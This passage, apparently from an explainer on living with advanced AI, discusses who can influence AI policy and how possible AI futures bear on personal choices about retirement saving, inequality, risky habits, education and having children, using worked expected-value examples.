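| AI company employee | Refuse work, report dangers, sign statements with colleagues | The company may replace them, and they may have contracts and shares to lose |
| Official | Write, block or enforce rules, and demand information | Vetoes, elections and competition with other countries |
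| Researcher | Measure what AI can do and build tools for inspecting it | Companies control access, and someone else has to act on the results |
| Donor | Pay for research, advocacy and campaigns | Opponents can spend more, and the money may go to the wrong project |
| Voter | Choose officials and tell them what to do | Each is one among many, and AI is one issue among many |

Officials have the most direct power. Newsom vetoed one AI bill and signed another. But hardly anyone becomes a governor, and governors mostly choose among bills that other people have written. A junior legislative aide who understands AI may have more influence than someone in that position usually has, because few of their colleagues will understand it.

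Employees of AI companies know things that outsiders don't, and their employers want to retain them. A thousand engineers who speak together are much harder to ignore or replace than one who refuses a task that a colleague may then do. Speaking out can still cost employees money. Kokotajlo expected to lose his shares, and Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September with a warning about extinction, has pledged to give his away.

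Researchers can give other people evidence to use in their arguments. METR's estimate of how much Anthropic has sped up came out weeks before Anthropic announced its delay, although Amodei didn't say that the estimate led to the delay. METR could make the estimate only because Anthropic invited it in. A legal right of access would make evaluators less dependent on a company's goodwill.

Donations make the most difference to groups with little money. The organisations behind SB 53 were tiny compared with the companies they were trying to regulate, so a modest grant could pay for a large part of their work. The same grant would make little difference in a national election. Leading the Future, a campaign group that wants lighter regulation of AI, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from investors and technology executives.

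Individual voters have the least power, but they need no special job, knowledge or wealth, and they can do more than vote. Theusch can't stop self-driving trucks on his own. But states have written most of America's AI rules so far, and his state House district in Minnesota has only about 43,000 people, compared with over 700,000 in a congressional district. If a few dozen truckers in one district wrote to their state representative about the same bill, the representative would probably notice.

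## Savings, careers and family plans if abundance may come

People can have a large personal stake in AI even if they have no influence over it. Ron Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver, feels he can't control what AI does to his job, but he still has to decide whether to pay into a pension.

A common argument against saving for a pension is that savings and a successful career won't matter whether AI goes well or badly, because the saver will be either very rich, like everyone else, or dead. On this view, the saver may as well enjoy the money now.

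### Musk's advice and an economist's reply

*Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Musk made the optimistic case against saving on a podcast in January. He told listeners not to worry about "squirreling money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years" because "it won't matter". He expects a universal high income, and he expects people to have better medical care within five years than anyone can get today.

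Many Americans have little saved. In a Federal Reserve survey, only 55% of adults had enough put aside for three months' expenses, and fewer than half could pay a $2,000 bill from savings. People with so little saved would suffer most if they took Musk's advice to stop saving and abundance came ten years late.

The economist Allison Schrager, who calls herself an AI optimist, replied in a Bloomberg column that AI can't suspend the laws of economics. The column, *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement* (Schrager, 2026; reprinted in Advisor Perspectives, 2026), goes through four possible futures.

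In the first scenario, AI resembles railways or electricity. Those inventions transformed daily life, but growth still averaged just under 2% a year between 1850 and 1929, so rising share prices probably wouldn't make up for how little Americans save. In the second, AI speeds up innovation itself and perhaps cures cancer. People live longer and need money for more years, and the wages of human carers probably rise. In the third, AI disappoints, share prices fall for years, and the government struggles to pay for pensions. She thinks Musk is right about saving only in the fourth, where AI kills everyone.

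Schrager's second future is much less extreme than Musk's, because people still have to pay other people to look after them. So she doesn't show that savings would matter if robots did nearly everything, but she gives several futures, at least as plausible as Musk's, in which his advice fails.

Some people who expect AGI within ten years give milder advice, such as taking the family trip to Italy now but still keeping an emergency fund. They reason that the money for the trip would add little to life in a very rich future and nothing if everyone is dead. One objection is that $1,000 in shares today might be worth $1 million by 2040, when there could be far better things to buy. The usual answer is that few people own anything likely to grow that fast, and that very rich people tend to be limited more by time than by money. Another objection is that people in countries without big AI companies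 have more reason to save, because their governments would have less to tax.

### A saver and a spender in four futures

The argument for not saving covers only two futures. To see how much the others matter, suppose two sisters, Ana and Beth, are both 45 and each have $40,000 a year to spend. Ana saves $4,000 of it every year and Beth spends everything. They will retire in 20 years and, unless AI kills them, live for another 20. If Ana earns 4% a year after inflation, she will have about $120,000, or $6,000 for each year of retirement. To keep things simple, suppose AI changes nothing until the year they retire.

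Extra money matters less to people who already have a lot. We can represent this by scoring a year in which someone spends c dollars as

100 × c/(c + 20,000).

Spending $20,000 in a year scores 50, spending $40,000 scores about 67, and no amount reaches 100. While the sisters are working, each year scores 64.3 for Ana and 66.7 for Beth, so saving lowers Ana's score by 2.4 points in each of those years. The table compares this loss with what her savings add to each year of retirement, using the same difference in value as the knee exercises.

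| Future | Probability | Beth spends | Ana spends | Ana's gain | Gain minus cost | Times probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 0.2 | – | – | 0 | −2.4 | −0.5 |
| Shared abundance | 0.3 | $1,000,000 | $1,600,000 | 0.7 | −1.7 | −0.5 |
| Slow change | 0.4 | $20,000 | $26,000 | 6.5 | 4.1 | 1.7 |
| Unequal abundance | 0.1 | $10,000 | $70,000 | 44.4 | 42.1 | 4.2 |

In shared abundance, everyone receives $1 million a year, about as much as the dividend in Plan A. Ana's investments have also grown a hundredfold. In unequal abundance, the government pays each sister only $10,000 a year, and Ana's investments have grown just tenfold because the fastest-growing companies never sold shares to the public.

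The total is 4.9 points in Ana's favour, and most of it comes from a future with a probability of only 10%. If catastrophe and shared abundance were the only possibilities, with probabilities of 40% and 60%, the total would be −1.9 and Beth would be right. So the common argument is valid for those two futures, but it leaves out the two in which Ana needs her savings.

Whether the sisters are optimists or pessimists makes little difference to the total. Moving 10 percentage points of probability from shared abundance to catastrophe changes it by less than 0.1.

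Whether Ana can keep her savings matters much more. If the government seized her shares in the unequal future, the total would fall to 0.4. If the chance of slow change also fell to 30% and the chance of catastrophe rose to 30%, the total would be −0.2, and she should have spent the money.

The answer also depends on the scoring rule, under which millionaires gain very little from more money. If a 60% rise in spending were equally good for everyone, an extra $600,000 would do as much for someone with $1 million as $12,000 does for someone with $20,000. Saving would then be worthwhile even in shared abundance.

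One rule of thumb is to estimate the chance that AI won't have transformed the economy by the time you retire, and to save that fraction of the usual amount. Ana would save 40% as much as she otherwise would. This makes sense if she'll need money only if change is slow, but she could also need it if abundance is unequal. Still, she doesn't need to save as much as possible to protect herself. If she saved only $2,000 a year, she would still get three quarters of her gain in the unequal future, because the first few thousand dollars help the most.

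### Why owning things might matter more after AGI

The writer Rudolf Laine thinks inequality will probably last if people survive superintelligence. Scott Alexander summarises and answers his argument in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*. Laine argues that once AI does all the work, including starting companies, nobody can get rich by working. Everyone can get equally good investment advice, so fortunes grow at about the same rate and stay in the same order. The best outcome he expects is something like a much richer and more unequal Norway, where everyone lives well but hardly anyone can change their position.

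Today, someone with money can't always buy the talent to use it well. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX, and Blue Origin had more money for most of its history, but SpaceX overtook it. If the best engineers were AI systems, anyone rich enough could run thousands of copies of them, and a poorer rival would have much less chance of winning.

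Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to keep growing because the rich save more and earn higher returns. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, argues that this was probably wrong about the past, because machines needed workers. A third hammer, for example, is little use to someone with two hands. So when the rich bought more machines, each machine earned them less, while better-equipped workers earned more. But robots that need no workers would stay useful however many there were, so nearly all income could end up with their owners.

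Ownership is already very unequal. The richest 1% of American households own 54% of publicly traded shares, and the poorest half own 1%. Poorer people who have any wealth tend to hold a larger share of it in their homes, which aren't useful for building robots. Private companies' share of all corporate capital has grown from 8% in 2000 to 19%, and most savers can't invest in them directly.

Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution. Trammell and Patel think it could reach about 0.95 after full automation, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest recorded figure for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

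They advise people who want a large share of the future to build up capital early, get into private AI companies and take unusually big risks, though they add that most who try this will go bust. This would be terrible advice for Ana, who wants a decent old age and doesn't need to outrank anyone.

To limit inequality, Trammell and Patel propose a global tax on capital that takes a larger share from richer people. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, disputes their claims that labour's share of income will fall to zero and that such a tax is essentially the only remedy. Even if both claims are true, workers wouldn't have to be poor. Trammell and Patel say wages might be very high in a fully automated economy, since a tiny share of an enormous output can still be a lot of money.

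### How small a share would be enough

Alexander uses the same point to answer people in Silicon Valley who fear falling into a "permanent underclass" if they don't get rich before AGI. In *Open Thread 415*, he calculates that if the economy grows a hundredfold, someone with $25,000 in shares today would have $2.5 million.

People who own no shares would need help, but only a little relative to the size of the economy. If the economy grew a hundredfold, 1% of it would be as large as the whole economy is now, so redistributing 1% of wealth would be enough to keep people as well off as they are today. After millionfold growth, when people might be settling the solar system, 0.0001% would be enough. In the United States, charity currently redistributes about 2% of income and the government about 25%.

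These figures make mass poverty look easy to avoid, but that depends on prices. If land and everything the rich want to build on it became a hundred times more expensive, 1% of the wealth wouldn't pay for today's homes. The money also has to reach the people who need it. Most American redistribution goes to Americans, so a farmer in a country with no AI industry would have to hope for aid from abroad.

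Laine would add that governments might lose their reasons to redistribute wealth once they no longer need workers, as in gradual disempowerment. Alexander thinks voters might still tax enormous fortunes, especially once the economy no longer depends on the rich to work or start companies.

LawAI's *Liberalism Forever* (2026) gives a historical reason for optimism. Karl Marx saw real dangers in industrialisation, such as falling wages and concentrated power, and expected a crisis. Instead, democratic governments and other liberal institutions steered their countries away from the worst outcomes, and wages are now far higher than in his day. This is a good reason not to assume that a bad trend will continue until society collapses. However, employers and armies needed people throughout that period, and Laine worries about what happens when they no longer need them.

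Alexander thinks the permanent underclass is mostly a myth, but he still recommends having some savings. The first people to lose their jobs might have a very bad time before the economy grows enough to make helping them cheap, and that period might last longer than their money. So he would side with Ana over Beth, at least until Ana has a reasonable amount saved.

### Comfort, rank and power

Some of this disagreement is about what counts as being left behind. Someone with free medical care and a large house could still be much poorer than her neighbour and have no say in how society is run.

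Alexander thinks that increasing a fortune from hundreds of thousands of dollars to tens of millions before superintelligence would bring little except pride. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, he jokes that, because Amodei has pledged to give away part of his wealth, the worst case is owning a moon in one of Amodei's galaxies.

People's rank could still depend on saving, even if everyone had the same income. In another of Alexander's examples, everyone receives $50,000 a year and investments grow a thousandfold in the first year. Someone who invests half of her first payment has $25 million the next year, while her friend who spent it all isn't in need but has only the next $50,000.

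Critics make a more serious version of this argument about the epilogue of "AI 2040: Plan A". In the epilogue, people can sell their claims to space, so those who are already rich could buy far more galaxies than anyone else. Because AI Futures Project presents the scenario as a recommendation, the critics worry that it will make permanent inequality seem acceptable to the people who write the rules.

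One critic argues that the extra galaxies would be more than luxuries, because if people could live for as long as their energy lasted, someone with a thousand galaxies might live a thousand times as long as someone with one. The critic compares the plan to Russia's privatization after the Soviet Union, when ordinary people received shares in state companies and sold them cheaply, and a few men took control of the economy.

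The critic suggests banning the sale of these claims, or handing out nearby space first and leaving later generations to allocate the rest. A ban would stop some harmless trades, such as a sale by someone who would rather have a house by the sea than a galaxy. Allocating space in stages seems better, because people could correct an unfair first round. But they would need rules to stop anyone from making thousands of copies of themselves to claim more in the next round.

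Borretti, in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, doubts that property would protect anybody and argues that shares are only worth something as long as the state respects them. Governments today have a reason to do so, because people won't work or invest if they expect to lose everything. But AI workers would keep working no matter who owned the company. In a major war, a government could take the shares, and the owners would have no army or workers to stop it. Borretti expects machines to replace the government too, because a state that waited for human decisions would lose to one that let machines decide.

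*On Owning Galaxies* similarly says that people who expect to swap AI shares for galaxies lack imagination. A reply defends lasting property rights as one of many possibilities, because AI might follow its developers' instructions, as it broadly does now, instead of deciding to redistribute everything.

Savings would secure a small investor part of the universe only if power were concentrated enough to shut most people out of space, but not so concentrated that trillionaires could also shut out someone with $100,000 in an index fund. That seems unlikely. The money is much more likely to help someone through a few years without work, which is a better reason to save it.

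### Staying alive for better medicine

Possible medical breakthroughs give people an extra reason to be careful now. Suppose a 35-year-old man has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of dying on his motorcycle. If he would otherwise live another 45 years, each year of riding shortens his life by about 16 days on average.

Now suppose he has a 20% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 10 years, a 50% chance of living another 45 years, and a 30% chance of living to 150. His average remaining life is 59 years, and a year of riding the motorcycle shortens it by about 21 days. The chance of a much longer life outweighs the chance of an early death, so AI increases the amount of life he can expect to lose by riding.

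This applies to other causes of early death too. Accidents, suicide and homicide cause about 58% of deaths among Americans aged 15 to 44, so for them, driving sober and getting help with depression matter more than worrying about the diseases of old age. Smoking in one's 20s may be less deadly if medicine can later repair the damage, but it harms people long before then.

Putting off treatment in the hope of a cure would be risky. Someone with a stable condition might reasonably avoid a dangerous operation if a safer one could arrive within ten years, but someone whose condition is getting worse might not be able to wait. Even if researchers discovered the cure tomorrow, regulators might approve it too late.

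The same reasoning is also a reason to spend time with elderly relatives. A 35-year-old who may live to 150 can hike in the Andes later, but her 88-year-old grandmother probably won't live long enough to benefit from new medicine. Visiting her is also worthwhile if nothing changes or if everyone dies in ten years, so it is a much safer choice than spending a pension.

### Is a long education still worth it?

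A long education pays off financially only if people still want to hire the graduate. Suppose an 18-year-old could train as an electrician for two years and then earn $50,000 a year, or study for eight years and then earn $110,000. If we ignore fees and taxes, she would finish the longer course $300,000 behind and need five years of work to catch up, which would take her until 13 years from now.

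Studying longer would leave her $180,000 worse off if AI took over both jobs in 10 years, but $180,000 better off if that took 16 years. The longer course therefore pays off if full automation comes on either of the AI Impacts survey's dates, 2042 or 2098, but someone who expects AGI within a decade might prefer the shorter one.

The jobs may not all disappear at once, though. Musk thinks AI will replace office workers first, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. That favours the electrician, whose work is physical. Jobs that depend on personal trust might also last longer, which gives a student reason to get good at working with people, whatever she studies.

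If shared abundance arrived soon after a student graduated, her earnings until then would hardly matter, but she would still have spent years studying. The possibility of abundance therefore gives her more reason to choose a subject she enjoys, and less reason to endure eight miserable years of study for the salary that follows.

### Having children

Delaying children in the hope of better fertility medicine is much riskier than postponing a holiday. Some people argue that women needn't hurry, because treatment will make pregnancy in one's 40s routine by the 2030s. This could be true, but if the treatment arrives late, a 33-year-old who waits ten years for it may never be able to have the child she wanted. She has good reason not to settle for the wrong partner, but that was already true before AI.

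Some people wonder whether to have children. In one online argument, a man who thought AI would more likely than not kill everyone within 20 years wrote that he probably wouldn't get to raise a family. A reader replied that he almost certainly could if he wanted to. The reader gave superintelligence only about a 1% chance of arriving in those 20 years, which explains much of their disagreement.

Others accepted that the danger was high but disagreed about whether to have children. One said he would rather have been born even if his parents had known he would die at ten. Another reader pointed out that until industrial times about half of all children died before 15. An opponent answered that those parents at least hoped each child would grow up, and that it was cruel to have a child you expected to die young. Another participant dreaded having a child he couldn't protect. A father said that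 even if the world ended tomorrow, he would still have loved the two years with his son.

These people disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and about how good having a child would turn out to be in one. Someone who thinks a happy childhood is worth having even if it ends at ten can favour having a child in all four futures, so the probabilities hardly affect their decision. The probabilities matter much more to someone who thinks it would be wrong to create such a short life.

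A couple could also wait to have children until after a good AI outcome. They would lose little if shared abundance comes and medicine lets them have children later, but if change is slow, they may wait too long. A couple who already want children and could give them a good life under slow change therefore shouldn't treat possible abundance as a reason to delay. AI is also not a reason for people who don't want children to have them.

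### When the best choice for yourself isn't the best for the world

Ana could put her next $100 into her pension or give it to a campaign for sharing the income from AI. Suppose she is one of a million people who each give $100, and together they raise the chance of shared instead of unequal abundance by 1 percentage point. Her average share of that increase is 1 in 100 million. If sharing would raise the incomes of 300 million people from $10,000 to $1 million a year, her share is equivalent to raising three people's incomes by that much. For her own retirement, the pension is clearly better, because her $100 will almost certainly not change which future she retires into.

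The same thing can happen with a career. Someone who joins a leading AI company may get shares that protect her if the economy becomes very unequal, but she might also speed up the AI race. Kokotajlo instead risked his OpenAI shares to speak freely. Alexander points out that people who only want the shares don't need the job, since anyone can buy Google stock, but he advises against putting most of one's savings in it.

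Fear of being left behind can lead many people to make choices that leave everyone worse off. If they believe that whoever is rich when AGI arrives will stay rich forever, they have a reason to take reckless risks and to oppose any safety rule that delays their getting rich. A credible promise to share the gains from AGI would weaken that reason, so it could make AI safer as well as fairer.

Alexander urges well-off people to stop pursuing more wealth in an abundant future and try to help instead. His example is St Veronica, who according to legend gave Jesus a cloth to wipe his face and is still famous, while the richest olive merchant in Jerusalem that year is forgotten. This appeals partly to self-interest, because he thinks future historians will study everyone alive today. But few people can count on being remembered like Veronica, and someone without three months' expenses in the bank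 should probably save that much first.
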